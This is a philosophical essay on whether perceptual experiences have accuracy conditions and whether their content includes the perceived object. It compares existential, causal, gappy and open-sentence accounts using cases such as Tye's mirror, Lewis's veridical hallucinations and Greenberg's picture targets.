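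When ball A is blue but looks red to Anna under the rigged lights, she sees its color wrongly even though her visual system is treating the light as it should. An optician would find no fault in her eyes. The *Ames room*, a lopsided room that looks rectangular through a peephole, produces a similar illusion: a person in one corner seems to be a giant and a person in the other seems tiny. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains Burge's view, such illusions arise because the same pattern of light at the eye could come from many different scenes. Even a healthy visual system will therefore get some of them wrong.

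By the definition above, Anna's visual system is inaccurate on this occasion, since ball A doesn't satisfy "Red(x)". That is correct as long as we don't take "inaccurate" to mean "faulty". Grush encourages this misreading when he explains the accuracy of a mechanism by asking whether the witness is "functioning well".

Burge argues that error and malfunction are different. An animal's predator alarm system might go off far too often, yet leave the animal better off because the false alarms made it stronger and more agile. The system would then be doing its biological job while misrepresenting the surroundings. Burge directs the argument at Dretske and Millikan, whom he accuses of reducing error to a failure of biological function. It doesn't apply to Evans's own test, because Evans asks whether the predicates fit the source object and doesn't mention biology. But a defender who took "the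 accuracy of the mechanism" to mean that the mechanism was working properly would have no answer to Burge.

The witness example makes this distinction harder to see because the witness is a whole person, so when the mechanism gets something wrong, a person has got it wrong. Anna's visual system is only a part of Anna. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Burge sharply distinguishes the processes that lead from the retina to perception from the state they produce. In his view, the perceiver doesn't carry out those processes, but the state belongs to the whole animal, which uses it to find food, get around obstacles and avoid danger. If he is right, an error in Anna's visual system isn't enough to show that there is a mistake in how things look to her.

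Evans could say that Anna herself is wrong only if she goes on to judge that the ball is red. This would suit the position that Burge attributes to him, on which an informational state becomes a perceptual state only within a framework of concepts. But even if Anna has heard about the lights and believes that the ball is blue, it will still look red to her when it isn't. Burge also points out that psychologists have considerable evidence of perception in young children and in animals without language. If error requires a judgement, and judgement requires concepts, it is hard to see how a creature without concepts could ever misperceive anything.

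A defender of Evans can find a better reply in his own words. Millikan quotes him on informational states that "fail to fit" their own objects, a phrase that describes the state itself rather than the system that produced it. The defender can therefore say that a perceptual state is accurate if and only if its source objects satisfy its content. Anna's state is then inaccurate because ball A is blue, even though no element of the state's content stands for ball A.

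Burge would probably still be dissatisfied, because he treats a state's content and the conditions under which it is accurate as inseparable, and this reply separates them. Anna's state and Ben's would have the same content, but paint on ball A would make only hers wrong. Someone who knew everything about that content would still have to find out which ball to look at to tell whether either state was accurate.

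## Two ways to make an open sentence true or false

Philosophers who want Anna's state to be right or wrong because of its content alone can put a quantifier in front of the open sentence. We can then work out whether the resulting sentence is true without knowing which ball Anna is looking at. The alternative is to leave "x" free and let the way Anna came to be in the state determine its value.

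The two methods often give the same result. Let φ(x) be the content and a the source object. If φ(a) is true, then ∃x φ(x) is also true, because a is an example. So any state that is accurate when a is the value of "x" is also accurate when an existential quantifier binds "x". But ∃x φ(x) can be true when φ(a) is false or when there is no source object, and philosophers have invented strange cases of this.

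### The existential view

In 1982 Colin McGinn argued that a statement of an experience's content shouldn't refer to the object of the experience. In a passage that Tye (2007) quotes in *Intentionalism and the Argument from No Common Content*, McGinn imagines someone looking at a Bible. Her experience is as of a thick brown book with "The Bible" written on it, and we shouldn't say which book it is. If we did, McGinn thinks, we would have to deny that two different objects can seem exactly the same. He later drops "book" as well, and allows only words for colour, surface texture, shape and the like.

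Ten years after McGinn specified what to leave out of the content, Martin Davies proposed adding a quantifier. On his view, the content of a visual experience may be that there is something of a certain size and shape, at a certain distance and in a certain direction. Roberto Pereira (2026), in *The Elusiveness of the Content of Perception Non-existential, Nonsingular, and Incomplete*, quotes Davies's remark that this content is the same whether the perceiver is looking at Fido or Fifi. Davies wanted to show that content without objects can still be fully true or false.

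Two main arguments support this *existential view*. First, Anna and Ben could not tell their balls apart, and on this view their states have the same content. Second, the state of someone who hallucinates a red ball can also have that content, even though she sees no object that could be part of it.

Tye thinks McGinn's conclusion doesn't follow. A content that includes ball A differs from one that includes ball B, but this doesn't mean the balls seem different, unless any difference in content has to show up in how things seem. Speaks relied on that premise in the case of the twins. Even readers who accept it have no reason yet to prefer Davies's quantifier to an open sentence, since "Red(x) and Ball(x)" leaves out the ball too, and a person can be in a state with that content whether or not she sees anything. But adding the quantifier makes the content false when she hallucinates and there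 is nothing red and round in front of her, which seems right.

### The hidden pillar and the hidden cube

The best-known problem for the existential view comes from Paul Grice's *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961), which is about what it takes to see an object, not about content. Suppose it looks to someone as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one, but an expert is producing the impression by stimulating that person's brain. If the impression would stay the same after the clock was removed, Grice thinks we would deny that the person sees the clock.

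In Grice's other example, a man seems to see a pillar in a certain place, and there is a pillar there. But a mirror stands between him and that pillar, reflecting a similar one from somewhere else. He sees the reflected pillar and not the hidden one, and Grice is tempted to say this is because the hidden pillar has no effect on how things look to him.

If the content of this man's experience is that there is a pillar of such a kind in such a place, the content is true because of a pillar he can't see. The pillar he does see is somewhere else. If the pillars are exactly alike, the reflected one differs from how it looks only in its position, so Tye changes the example to make the error more obvious. A mirror stands at 45 degrees in front of the viewer, with a yellow cube behind it. The mirror reflects a white cube off to the right, which special lighting makes look yellow. On the existential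 view, the viewer's experience is accurate because there is a yellow cube straight ahead. But the cube he sees is white, so Tye denies that the experience is accurate without qualification.

Tye himself works out a reply for the existentialist. She can say that for the white cube to look yellow is just for it to cause, in the way that seeing involves, an experience with the content that there is a yellow cube ahead. The man then misperceives the white cube by having an experience whose content is true. Tye calls this a "veridical illusion" and admits that his arguments against it don't refute the existential view. He even uses the mirror case against philosophers who put the white cube into the content and call the experience simply inaccurate, since there appears to be a yellow cube ahead and there is one.

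This reply is consistent, but it weakens the case for saying that experiences have accuracy conditions at all. A large part of that case was the judgement that an experience is wrong when a red fish looks blue, and people who make that judgement are judging the fish they see. Pereira points out that inaccurate content is supposed to explain why an experience is illusory. If a person can misperceive an object through entirely accurate content, something else has to explain the illusion.

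### Veridical hallucination

A hallucination can also happen to be right. Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, begins with the idea that someone sees if and only if the scene before her eyes causes a visual experience that matches it. He then describes cases in which this happens and nobody sees anything:

- A wizard stands in front of a man and casts a spell. The spell makes the man hallucinate at random, and by luck he hallucinates a wizard casting a spell.
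- A surgeon has taken a man's brain out of his skull and put it before his eyes, with the nerves stretched but intact. The brain is hallucinating at random, and what it produces is an experience of a brain that looks just like it.
- A blind man has electrodes in his brain that can give him only one experience, of a certain landscape. A light meter on his head turns them on whenever the scene is bright enough, and he happens to be facing a landscape of exactly that sort.

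Lewis thinks these people don't see, because their experiences would not have changed to match a different scene. If a dragon had been there instead of the wizard, the spell would have produced an experience of a dragon only by another stroke of luck.

In Tye's version, the object doesn't cause the experience. Light from a blue bouncing ball reaches a man's retina, but a neuroscientist blocks the signal there and, by coincidence, stimulates the man's visual cortex just as the signal would have done. Tye says that this experience is accurate, since the world is just as it appears. Pereira disagrees, and thinks the existential view is less plausible because it makes the content true. It isn't obvious who is right. The man's experience matches what is in front of him only by luck, and people who call the experience wrong may be objecting to the luck.

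### Putting the cause into the content

John Searle proposed in 1983 that the experience also represents its own cause. On this proposal, as Pereira presents it, the content of Anna's state would be:

there is an x such that x is red and x is a ball and the fact that x is there causes this very experience

In Tye's mirror case this content is false, because the yellow cube straight ahead isn't causing the experience. It is also false when the neuroscientist blocks the signal.

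Tyler Burge objected that this demands too much of the perceiver. A toddler or a dog can see a ball, but it is hard to believe that either represents its own experience and what causes it. Searle answered that the perceiver need not be aware that the causal relation is part of the content, and that finding it there may take difficult philosophical analysis. Years later he complained that critics thought he meant people *see* the causal relation. In an earlier paper, *The Singular Relational plus Relativistic Content View* (de Sá Pereira 2017), Pereira replies that this misses the point, because Searle still attributes the relation to the perceiver as part of how the world is presented to her, whether or not anyone sees it.

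The clause also fails in Lewis's wizard case. A man hallucinates a wizard while a real wizard stands before him and causes the hallucination, so everything in the content is true. Searle could require the object to cause the experience in the way objects do when people see them. But as Tye says, whatever separates the right sort of causal chain from the wrong sort is surely not something a person can perceive.

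Tye's best argument is about a police radar gun. An officer points it at Claude's Ferrari and it registers 90 miles per hour. Claude gets the ticket rather than Paul, who drives a Porsche, because the reading has a certain causal relation to the Ferrari. Nobody would conclude that the gun represents this relation, or represents the car as Claude's. The relation only determines which car's speed the reading has to match. Tye sees no clear reason to treat visual experience differently.

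### Hill and Sainsbury

Christopher Hill keeps the content unchanged and adds an account of which object a person sees. According to the passage Pereira quotes, a person is perceptually aware of an object if and only if three conditions hold. Her experience has the content that there is a single object with certain qualities in a certain place, the object is causally responsible for the experience, and the object comes closer than any other cause of the experience to satisfying that content.

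Hill can explain why the man in front of the mirror sees the white cube. The lighting and the mirror also help cause the experience, but they are much less like a yellow cube. But the yellow cube behind the mirror still makes the content true, so Hill has at most explained what the man misperceives.

Hill's conditions also give the wrong answer in Lewis's brain example. The hallucinating man has an experience as of a brain in front of him, his own brain causes it, and no other cause matches what he seems to see nearly as well, so Hill would have to say that the man sees his own brain. Because Hill relies partly on fit to select the object, he also faces a milder form of Evans's objection to description theories, that we can perceive an object even if it looks nothing like it really is.

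Mark Sainsbury changes the condition for accuracy so that a perceptual content is correct if and only if "there are perceived objects of which it is nonaccidentally true". This deals with the mirror case, since the man doesn't perceive the yellow cube, and the white cube he does perceive isn't yellow. It also deals with hallucinations, since a man who perceives nothing can't have a content that is true of perceived objects.

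Pereira tests the proposal on another of Tye's examples. A man wears lenses that swap red with green and left with right. In front of him are a red cube on the right and a green cube on the left. The red cube looks green and appears to be on the left, while the green cube looks red and appears to be on the right. So it looks to him as if there is a green cube on the left and a red cube on the right, and there is. He perceives both cubes and is wrong about the color and position of each, but the content is true of the pair.

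Pereira thinks the experience is not true by accident, because there would still have been a red cube and a green cube if the man had taken off the lenses. Sainsbury could reply that we should keep the lenses on and change the cubes. If someone painted the red cube green, both cubes would look red and the experience would be false, so it was only luck that it was true. This seems a fair answer to the original example. But suppose the cubes light up, and an electrical circuit ensures that whenever one is red the other is green. However often the colours change places, it will always look to the man as if they are where they in fact are. The content is then reliably true of the cubes he perceives, even though he is wrong about each of them.

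Sainsbury asks only whether there are perceived objects that fit, not whether the cube that *looks* to be on the left is on the left. The witness who mixed up Tony and Rathbone raised the same problem, and the remedy is again to pair each variable with a particular object.

"Nonaccidentally" is also hard to define. Pereira explains it by asking whether the experience would still have been accurate in similar situations. But *Censored Vision*, a discussion of Lewis's paper, quotes a case in which a man's eyes work perfectly and give him an experience that matches the scene, while a censor stands by to ensure that he would have had the same experience if the scene had been different. The censor never has to act. By Pereira's test, the man's experience is accurate only by accident. Yet the light, his eyes and his brain are all working as they would for anyone else looking at the scene, so he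 seems to see it.

### Leaving the variable free

The radar gun suggests a simpler approach. Its reading is like the open sentence "x is going at 90 miles per hour", and the value of "x" is the car the officer pointed it at. Pereira gives perceptual states contents of this kind. He holds that the content is an open sentence, that by itself it is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and that we evaluate it at whatever caused the state. If a state has the content φ(x) and its cause is a, then

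the state is accurate if and only if φ(a) is true.

For Tye's mirror, φ(x) is "x is yellow and x is a cube and x is straight ahead", and the white cube is the value of "x". The white cube doesn't satisfy φ(x), so the experience is inaccurate, whatever is behind the mirror. For the man with the lenses, the content is "x is green and on the left, and y is red and on the right". The red cube on the right made it look to him as if there was something green on the left, so that cube is the value of "x". The other cube is the value of "y", and neither cube satisfies its part of the open sentence.

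This condition also defined mechanism accuracy, but Pereira applies it to the perceiver's own state, as a defender of Evans needed to do to answer Burge. Pereira says that the perceiver is *acquainted* with the cube, meaning that she is in direct contact with it through a causal chain, although nothing in the content stands for it. He sees this as a way of keeping what is right in naive realism.

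Pereira takes the framework from another of Lewis's papers, on language. A *context* is the time, place and possible world in which someone speaks, along with everything else true of that situation. An *index* is a list of features, such as a speaker, a time, a place and a world. We can change each feature separately, even if no real situation could have the resulting combination, such as a speaker and a time before his birth. We need both because some words make us evaluate part of a sentence at a time, place or world other than the speaker's. Suppose Clare says in Oslo, "It has rained here." The context supplies Oslo for "here". Her sentence is true if "it is raining here" was true at some earlier time, so we move the time in the index into the past and keep the place as Oslo. Pereira puts the perceived object, the perceiver, the time and the causal relation between object and experience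 into the context and index, and keeps them out of the content.

He may not need the index. Lewis introduced it because words like "has" shift the time of evaluation, but nothing in vision seems to work like a tense and shift Anna's state from ball A to another ball. An assignment in Tarski's sense would serve the same purpose more simply, given a rule that each variable takes the object that caused the corresponding part of the state.

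François Recanati uses shifts because he considers memory as well as perception, and he compares the two to tenses. When someone sees a pillar, we evaluate a content at the present time and at the object causing the experience. When she remembers the pillar, we evaluate the same content at a past time. Pereira thinks this is a better account of perceptual judgements than of perception itself, since Recanati doesn't separate the two sharply. Pereira also cites Berit Brogaard (2010), who described the content of an experience as a complex of properties that may or may not be true of a given object, and Fred Dretske (1995), who held that a person who hallucinates represents properties that nothing there has. None of these ideas requires an object in the content, and Pereira argues that his own version also suits Ned Block's examples of seeing light or motion without seeing any distinct object.

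### What does a hallucination have to fit?

If there is no source object, nothing supplies a value for "x". Pereira has given different answers to this.

In the 2017 paper he evaluates the content at the object that would *normally* cause an experience of that type, and counts hallucinations as false. But an experience of a red ball has no single normal cause. Thousands of different balls could produce it, so the rule doesn't select an object. The rule also fails in a case where it does select one. He imagines a hologram of a yellow cube projected over a real yellow cube, and says that the real cube would normally cause the experience. The content is then true of the real cube even though he counts the experience as an illusion, which is the same mismatch he criticizes in his opponents' views.

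In 2026 Pereira mostly relies on the actual cause. A hallucination also has actual causes, such as the electrodes in the man's brain. "x is a blue ball" would be false if we evaluated it at an electrode, but only because the electrode isn't a blue ball. In Lewis's example, the hallucination of a brain is caused by a brain that looks exactly right and is in exactly the right place, so the hallucination would be accurate. Pereira therefore has to exclude causes that don't act as perceived objects do, and he does say that an experience without a suitable cause isn't a perception and is neither inaccurate nor illusory.

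Yet Pereira also says that people who hallucinate represent properties "as if they were instantiated", which sounds like a mistake on their part. In one of Tye's examples, a man called Sebastian hallucinates a large spider on his leg and reaches for a book to hit it with. Surely something has gone wrong here. Pereira could say that Sebastian's mistake is his belief that there is a spider, and that the experience misled him without being inaccurate, like the car in the driveway. That position is coherent, but the existential view has a simpler account, on which the experience is false because there is no spider.

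Pereira also writes that the best model of perceptual content is an open sentence with free variables "(or a demonstrative)". These are not interchangeable. A free variable stands for nothing until something outside the sentence gives it a value. A demonstrative such as "that" picks out an object when used successfully, and on David Kaplan's theory, which Tye summarises, that object becomes part of what the speaker says. If Anna's and Ben's states contained demonstratives of this sort, they would have different contents, and Pereira would hold the singular view he rejects. In a hallucination, the demonstrative would have nothing to pick out, so on Tye's reading of Kaplan it would have a meaning but no content.

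Perhaps Pereira has in mind only the meaning of "that", which is the same for everyone who uses it. Kaplan treats this meaning as a rule that takes us from a situation to an object, and it could be common to Anna, Ben and a person who hallucinates. But then the rule for choosing the object would be part of what the state contributes, and Pereira wants to leave it out. His view is clearer without the words in brackets. (Burge's reasons for thinking that perception does need something like "that" are a separate matter.)

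The table compares the views in five cases: ordinary seeing, an illusion in which a blue ball looks red and no red ball is there, Tye's mirror, and two veridical hallucinations. The last column gives the results on the assumption that only an object the person sees can supply a value.

| | Existential content | Existential content with Searle's causal clause | Assigned content |
|---|---|---|---|
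| Anna sees a red ball that looks red | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A blue ball looks red | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| A white cube in a mirror looks yellow, with a yellow cube behind the mirror | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| A man hallucinates a blue ball while a neuroscientist blocks the signal from a real one | Accurate | Inaccurate | Neither |
| A wizard's spell makes a man hallucinate a wizard | Accurate | Accurate, unless the clause requires the right kind of causing | Neither |

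The mirror case is the strongest reason to prefer assigned content, which is plausibly false there because the cube the man sees isn't yellow. Those who share Tye's feeling that the world is still as it appears can say that the existential sentence is also true. The hallucination cases are a weaker reason to prefer assigned content, because people disagree about what the verdicts should be.

### The lamp, the surface and the retina

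All this assumes we know which cause supplies the value of "x". If the value were the lamp overhead, Anna's state would nearly always be wrong, because the lamp isn't a red ball. Grice saw the same difficulty for his account of seeing, since a person's eyes and the sun also help to cause her visual impressions.

H. H. Price had tried to exclude causes such as the sun and the eyes from what is perceived by separating *standing* conditions from *differential* ones. A change in the sun or the eyes would alter all of someone's visual impressions, whereas a change in a ball they see would alter only some of them. Grice replies with the case of a man who sees several objects on a dark night, each lit by its own torch. Tampering with one torch affects only the impression of the object it lights, so the torch is as much a differential condition as the object. But the man may not see the torch, which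 may be hidden.

Grice's own solution is to point to examples. A person sees an object if it helps cause their impression in the same kind of way that a hand in good light makes it look as if there is a hand there. He leaves it to "the specialist" to say what kind of way that is, and finds nothing absurd in an everyday concept that leaves some details for science to specify.

Lewis doubts that the specialist can fill the gap with a description of the normal process. A blind person might one day see with a small television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain, and he thinks we include such processes because we already know someone could see by them. His alternative is that experience should depend on the scene in the right way, but this doesn't determine which cause to choose either. He says he is analysing what it is to see, not what it is to see a particular thing, which he regards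 as harder.

Dependence may help if we consider one property at a time. As a ball rolls away from Anna, its image on her retina shrinks, but the ball still looks about the same size. So the apparent size depends on the ball in a way that it doesn't on the image, which is a reason to choose the ball over the retina. The torch is harder to exclude, because a red torch can make a white ball look red. But changing the torch's shape wouldn't normally change the apparent shape of the ball.

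None of this distinguishes the ball from the side of it that faces Anna. In *Causality and Perception*, McGinn asks whether the clock itself or only its surface causes the impression of a clock. Phillips (2017), in *Inscrutability and visual objects*, argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether states of the visual system represent whole bodies or their facing surfaces, because both interpretations are equally acceptable.

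For much of what Anna sees, this does not matter. If the content is only "x is red and x is in front of me", either the ball and its front both satisfy it or neither does. It would matter if someone replaced the ball with a hollow half-ball, its curved side towards her. The surface she faces would be exactly as it looks, but the object would not be a ball. Whether her state is then accurate depends on whether its content includes "Ball(x)" or only something weaker about how the visible side curves, as McGinn's restriction to colour, texture and shape might suggest.

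## Whether the content needs an element that picks out the object

Evans, Davies and Pereira all leave ball A out of the content of Anna's state, and many philosophers think this is a mistake. When Anna looks at the ball, she can immediately judge "that is red". In *Particular Thoughts & Singular Thought*, Martin argues that someone who looks at a duck can judge "that is a duck", and that this is her reason for thinking there is a duck in the area, not the other way round. It would be odd if her experience supplied only the general claim and she derived the particular one from it.

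McGinn and Davies agree that experiences lead to and justify thoughts about particular objects. They deny that this requires the object to be in the content of the experience, and they argue that it isn't.

### The substitution argument

The argument goes like this:

1. If ball B had been in ball A's place, things would have seemed exactly the same to Anna.
2. If things seem exactly the same in two experiences, the experiences have the same content.
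3. So her experience of ball A has the same content as the experience she would have had of ball B.
4. An experience of ball B would not have a content that names ball A.
5. So the content of her experience doesn't name ball A.

Nobody can tell the balls apart by looking, so the doubtful premise is the one Speaks relied on, that experiences in which things seem the same have the same content. Davies accepts that premise because he takes perceptual content to be "a matter of how the world seems to the experiencer" (quoted in Martin).

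Martin gives a better reason for it, which is that philosophers use content largely to sort mental states into kinds. Suppose someone sees a rubber duck called Huey, sees Huey again, and then sees Dewey, an identical duck from the same production line. If the ducks are part of the content, her first two experiences are of one kind and her third is of another. But the first experience felt no more like the second than like the third. If contents are to match our sense of which experiences are alike, all three should have the same content.

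We also use content to say when an experience is accurate, and for that purpose it seems to matter which object someone sees. Martin gives an example much like Tye's mirror case. A rose-tinted prism makes a white candle on a woman's right look pink and seem to be straight ahead, where there really is a pink candle. If the tint were removed, the white candle would look white but still seem to be straight ahead. Her experience would improve in one way, because she would no longer be wrong about the candle's colour, only its position. But on the existential view it would get worse, because there is a pink candle straight ahead and no white one, so removing the tint would make a true content false.

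Martin doesn't think this is conclusive. McGinn and Davies could reply that when we call the second experience better, we are considering which candle caused it, and that this is separate from its content. Pereira's view has just this form.

### Burge's "that"

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that a perceptual state has an element that singles out a particular thing, along with general elements called *attributives*, which function to group things by kind, property or relation. On this view, the content of Anna's state is something like "that ball is red", and either kind of element can fail. A person can use concepts to think that cats are mammals without having any particular cat in mind, but Burge holds that attributives can't work without a context.

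In some of his earlier writings on thought, Burge says that the content would be the same in a case like Anna's seeing ball B instead of ball A. *Perceptual Demonstrative Thought* (Crawford, 2018) quotes him as saying that a person who meets a duplicate has "the same belief-content in both situations" and applies it to a different thing. In Martin's example, Barry and Harry each think "I am hungry". In one sense they think the same thing, but Barry's thought is true if Barry is hungry and Harry's is true if Harry is. Similarly, two experiences can share a content that includes a "that", provided "that" can refer to different things on different occasions. The substitution argument would then show only that the content has no *name* for ball A, which Burge could accept.

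He can also reject the premise that experiences in which things seem the same have the same content. In a passage Martin quotes, he includes the particular *application* of a demonstrative element (the event of applying it on one occasion) in a thought's content. If the same holds for perception, Anna's look at ball A and her look at ball B differ in content because they involve different applications. But two looks at ball A a minute apart would then also differ in content, and the difference between the balls is no reason to distinguish those two looks.

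For hallucination, Burge needs an extra rule. Crawford sets out his truth conditions for demonstrative thoughts, using a wounded raccoon as the example. In a simplified form:

If a person uses "that" to refer to an object x, her thought "that is wounded" is true if and only if x is wounded.

This doesn't cover someone who hallucinates a raccoon, because she refers to nothing. According to Martin, Burge has long favoured a logic in which a simple sentence with an empty term is false. Applied to perception, that logic makes the man who hallucinates a wizard wrong even though a real wizard stands before him, whereas the existential view makes him right. Burge's logic also makes Sebastian wrong about the spider on his leg, which Pereira couldn't say about Sebastian's experience.

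Crawford also reports that Burge writes the content of the belief about the raccoon as "Wounded(y)", with a free variable in place of the demonstrative. This is surprising because "Wounded(y)" is an open sentence, and Burge's charge against Evans was that an open sentence can't be of a particular object.

So Burge and Evans don't really disagree about the formula. Burge uses the free variable to represent a thinker's act of applying her thought to an object. Evans needs no such act for a camera, because the camera's history determines which ball goes with "x". In Anna's case both would choose ball A, and for much the same reason, that it affected her eyes in the right way. But Burge would describe a hallucination as having an element that fails to pick out an object, while Evans would describe it simply as a state without a source object.

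### A slot for the object

Tye, who rejected the premise about seeming in his reply to McGinn, thinks the content of Anna's experience has a slot that ball A fills. When someone hallucinates, the slot is empty and the content is *gappy*. The rest of the content (red, round, straight ahead) is the same for ball A, ball B and a hallucination, so Tye can say that how things seem depends only on this common part.

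A gappy content closely resembles "Red(x) and Ball(x)". Tye and Evans therefore give similar accounts of a person who hallucinates, and differ mainly about a person who sees something. When someone sees a ball, Tye puts the ball into the content, while Evans treats it as something the content ought to fit. Anyone who believes in gappy contents also has to decide whether they are false or neither true nor false, as Pereira did for open sentences with no source object.

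Content consisting only of an object and its properties might still be too coarse. Schellenberg (2017), in *In Defense of Perceptual Content*, uses Ernst Mach's example of a shape that someone sees first as a square and then as a diamond, without moving. The shape stays the same, so Schellenberg concludes that the viewer's way of representing it has changed. On her view, people represent objects by using *perceptual capacities*, which are abilities to discriminate things and single them out. The capacities Anna uses and the ball she singles out with them make up the content of her perceptual state.

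Schellenberg can therefore accept the disputed premise in one sense and reject it in another. According to The Brains Blog's *perceptual content* (2018), experiences that feel the same involve the same capacities and so share a *content type*. The *token content*, the content of one experience on one occasion, also includes any object the person singles out. Anna and Ben therefore have the same content type but different token contents. Someone who hallucinates a red ball uses the same capacities but singles out nothing, much as a hand can make the same grasping movement with no cup there. In *The Gappy Content of Hallucination*, Schellenberg holds that a gap in the content marks this failure.

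Schellenberg's content type seems to play the role of Evans's open sentence, and the object in the token content plays the role of his "of". She still counts the object as part of the content because, on her view, representing a ball and being in perceptual contact with it depend on each other. Anna is in contact with ball A by using the same capacities that give her a representation of it. This may well be true, but it doesn't clearly show that the object is part of the content. Some cameras have to find a face and focus on it before they take a picture, and we can still describe how the print shows things without mentioning whose face it was.

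Crawford defends a different combination of views, about thoughts rather than perceptual states. He holds that thoughts about duplicates share their content because the duplicates share their observable properties, but that a person who hallucinates has no such thought, because there is no object whose properties could give it content. Whether or not he is right, duplicates and hallucinations raise separate questions. Someone could accept the substitution argument and still think that a hallucination lacks the kind of content Anna's state has.

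### What two experiences share

Martin tries to keep the intuitions on both sides. He distinguishes the *phenomenal character* of an experience, which it can share with other experiences, from its *phenomenal nature*, which belongs to that one event. He compares this to faults in a duck factory. If Huey and Dewey come off the line with the same stain, an engineer will treat the two events as the same kind of fault, though they involve different ducks. Asking whether the events are of the same kind already sets aside which duck was involved.

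On this account, the experiences of Huey and Dewey have the same content, which is object-independent, like an open sentence or Burge's "that". The content and the occasion together determine which duck has to be yellow for the experience to be accurate. Martin thinks a full description of what one of these experiences is like has to mention that duck. A hallucination can have the same content, but there is no duck for its description to mention.

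John McDowell objects to accounts like this. He argues that if someone can have the same content with nothing before her mind, then the content can't be what puts an object before her mind when she does see one. Martin replies that the argument assumes that anything true of what an experience is like must also be true of every experience of the same kind. On his view, Huey can be part of what this experience is like without being part of what another experience of the same kind is like.

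It is still a little strange to call a difference phenomenal when Anna could never notice it. Martin would say that to compare what the experiences are like is only to compare their qualities, which really are the same. But then one may wonder what the phenomenal nature adds to the fact that she is seeing ball A, which nobody disputed. (Martin is defending a position he doesn't hold. He finds it plausible that the objects we see are constituents of our experiences, as naive realists believe, and he doubts that introspection alone could decide the matter.)

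Martin also objects to Evans's account, on which a perception of a ball and a later memory of it embody the same information, much as a print and a good copy of it do. A good copy can look exactly like the original, but remembering a ball isn't like seeing it again. The memory presents the ball as something from one's own past. Martin concludes that Evans's notion of information misses the way a memory derives from an earlier perception. Evans has a reply, because he allows states with the same information to have different contents. The content of the memory could be "x was red, and I saw x", rather than an exact copy of the perception's content.

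### Pictures and their targets

Evans began with a photograph, and the strongest rival account of photographs is Gabriel Greenberg's. In 2018 he distinguished three things about a picture. Its *singular content* is the particular things it is of, and its *attributive content* is the properties and relations it ascribes to them. Its *target* is the scene it has the function of fitting, where a scene is a possible situation from a certain viewpoint at a certain time. He defines a picture as accurate if and only if the things in its singular content have the properties in its attributive content in the target scene.

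The artist's intentions usually determine a drawing's target, and the camera's function determines a photograph's target, which is typically the scene in front of the lens. No one needs to have seen the target. For example, an artist can set out to draw the Sphinx from the air, or as it will be in a hundred years.

The term "target" comes from Robert Cummins, whose 1996 book distinguished what a mental representation represents from what it is supposed to represent on a given occasion. He explained error as a mismatch between the two. If a chess player tries to remember the position on the board but remembers the bishop one square out, she represents a chess position, but not the one she was trying to remember. Greenberg adapts the idea and uses "target" for the scene against which we evaluate a content.

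Greenberg supports the distinction with a story about Cubey, a cube with a star painted on it. A man sees Cubey for the first time on his desk. The next day he sits down in a forest to draw what he sees, but without realising it he hallucinates the whole of yesterday's scene and draws Cubey on the desk. Greenberg takes this drawing to be of Cubey but inaccurate, since the man was trying to draw the forest. If the man had sat at the desk and drawn Cubey there, he could have produced an accurate drawing of the same cube that looked just the same. The two drawings would differ only in their targets.

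Evans's source object is supposed to be both what the picture is of and what we have to compare it with. In the forest case, it can't be both. If the mechanism is just the man's eyes and hand that day, its input was the trees, but he hasn't drawn trees. If the mechanism includes his memory, its input was Cubey on the desk. The drawing is then of Cubey, as it should be, but Cubey was just as the man drew it, so we have to compare the drawing with the forest to find the mistake. The faulty camera that printed last week's cat raised the same difficulty. Evans may have overlooked it because a working camera takes its input from the scene it is meant to record.

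He could repair the account by letting the source object determine what the picture is of and adding a separate target. Let φ(x) be the content, a the source object and s the target scene. The picture is accurate if and only if φ(a) is true in s. Cubey is not on a desk in the forest, so the drawing is inaccurate. The content still does not need to include a name for Cubey.

Greenberg would object that Cubey belongs in the content. He shows that a picture isn't simply of whatever is visible in its target, since Cubey isn't in the forest, or of whatever fits its attributive content, since many cubes might fit. Neither argument affects Evans, who relies on the picture's history. Greenberg also imagines a second cube, Yebuc, in the same arrangement on another desk. He thinks that, in one sense, what the picture of Cubey depicts isn't so in Yebuc's scene, though he admits that we can ignore which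 cube it is when we like. The repaired account explains both reactions, because Yebuc satisfies φ(x) in that scene but φ(a) is false there. For photographs, at least, the remaining disagreement seems mostly about whether to call φ(x) or φ(a) the content.

Greenberg suspects that perceptual states have targets too, in their case the scene around the perceiver. Matthen has a similar idea in *Image Content*. He argues that an image is only of a *type* of situation. It can't refer to an individual or express negation or quantification (there is no image of all tigers being striped). In perception, we take the image to be of the situation here and now, and this makes it true or false. If he is right, the image contains neither Burge's "that" nor Davies's quantifier. Matthen does think that perceptual experience is of particular objects, but he attributes this to something outside the image.

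If the target of Sebastian's hallucination is the scene around him, the hallucination doesn't fit its target, because there is no spider on his leg. But fitting the scene can't be all that matters, because the man who hallucinates a wizard has a real wizard in front of him, so his hallucination does fit.

### Following one thing among many

Anna usually looks at things for longer than the single moment a photograph shows. Matthen describes a row of transparent objects that turn blue one after another, from left to right, each going clear again before the next turns blue. He compares this with one blue object that moves from left to right. Blue appears in a series of places either way, but the second display looks different because one thing seems to take its colour with it, and a list of colours and places leaves out this difference. If the objects in the row change colour fast enough, they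 look like a single moving thing too.

Martin gives an example in which nothing seems to move. A woman stares at a blue paper cross, unaware that it is at the front of a densely packed stack whose crosses dissolve imperceptibly one by one. It looks to her as if one cross is there throughout. She is under a kind of illusion, yet at every moment there is a blue cross in front of her. The existentialist might propose the content "there is a single blue cross there the whole time". But this is also true, because the cross at the back of the stack has been there all along, hidden like Grice's pillar.

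Martin concludes that we need to bring in a particular thing. But a free variable is enough if it occurs in both parts of a content such as:

x was a blue cross a minute ago and x is a blue cross now

The source object for the first part is a cross that has since dissolved, and for the second it is the cross she sees now. No single value of "x" is right for both, so her experience is inaccurate.

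Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm showed in 1988 that people are good at keeping track of particular things. Their subjects watched ten identical items on a screen. The experimenters marked up to five of them at the start, and then all ten moved at random, with nothing to distinguish the marked ones. When one of the items later changed, the subjects had to say whether it was one they were following.

Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that the visual system keeps hold of several items at once, because their subjects did better than they could have by switching attention quickly from one marked item to the next and remembering where each had been. For one of their displays, they calculated that this method would be right at most about 40% of the time, even on generous assumptions about how fast attention moves. The subjects were right 87% of the time. Pylyshyn compared keeping hold of the items to keeping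 a finger on each of them, which would let someone stay in touch with a thing without knowing its colour or shape.

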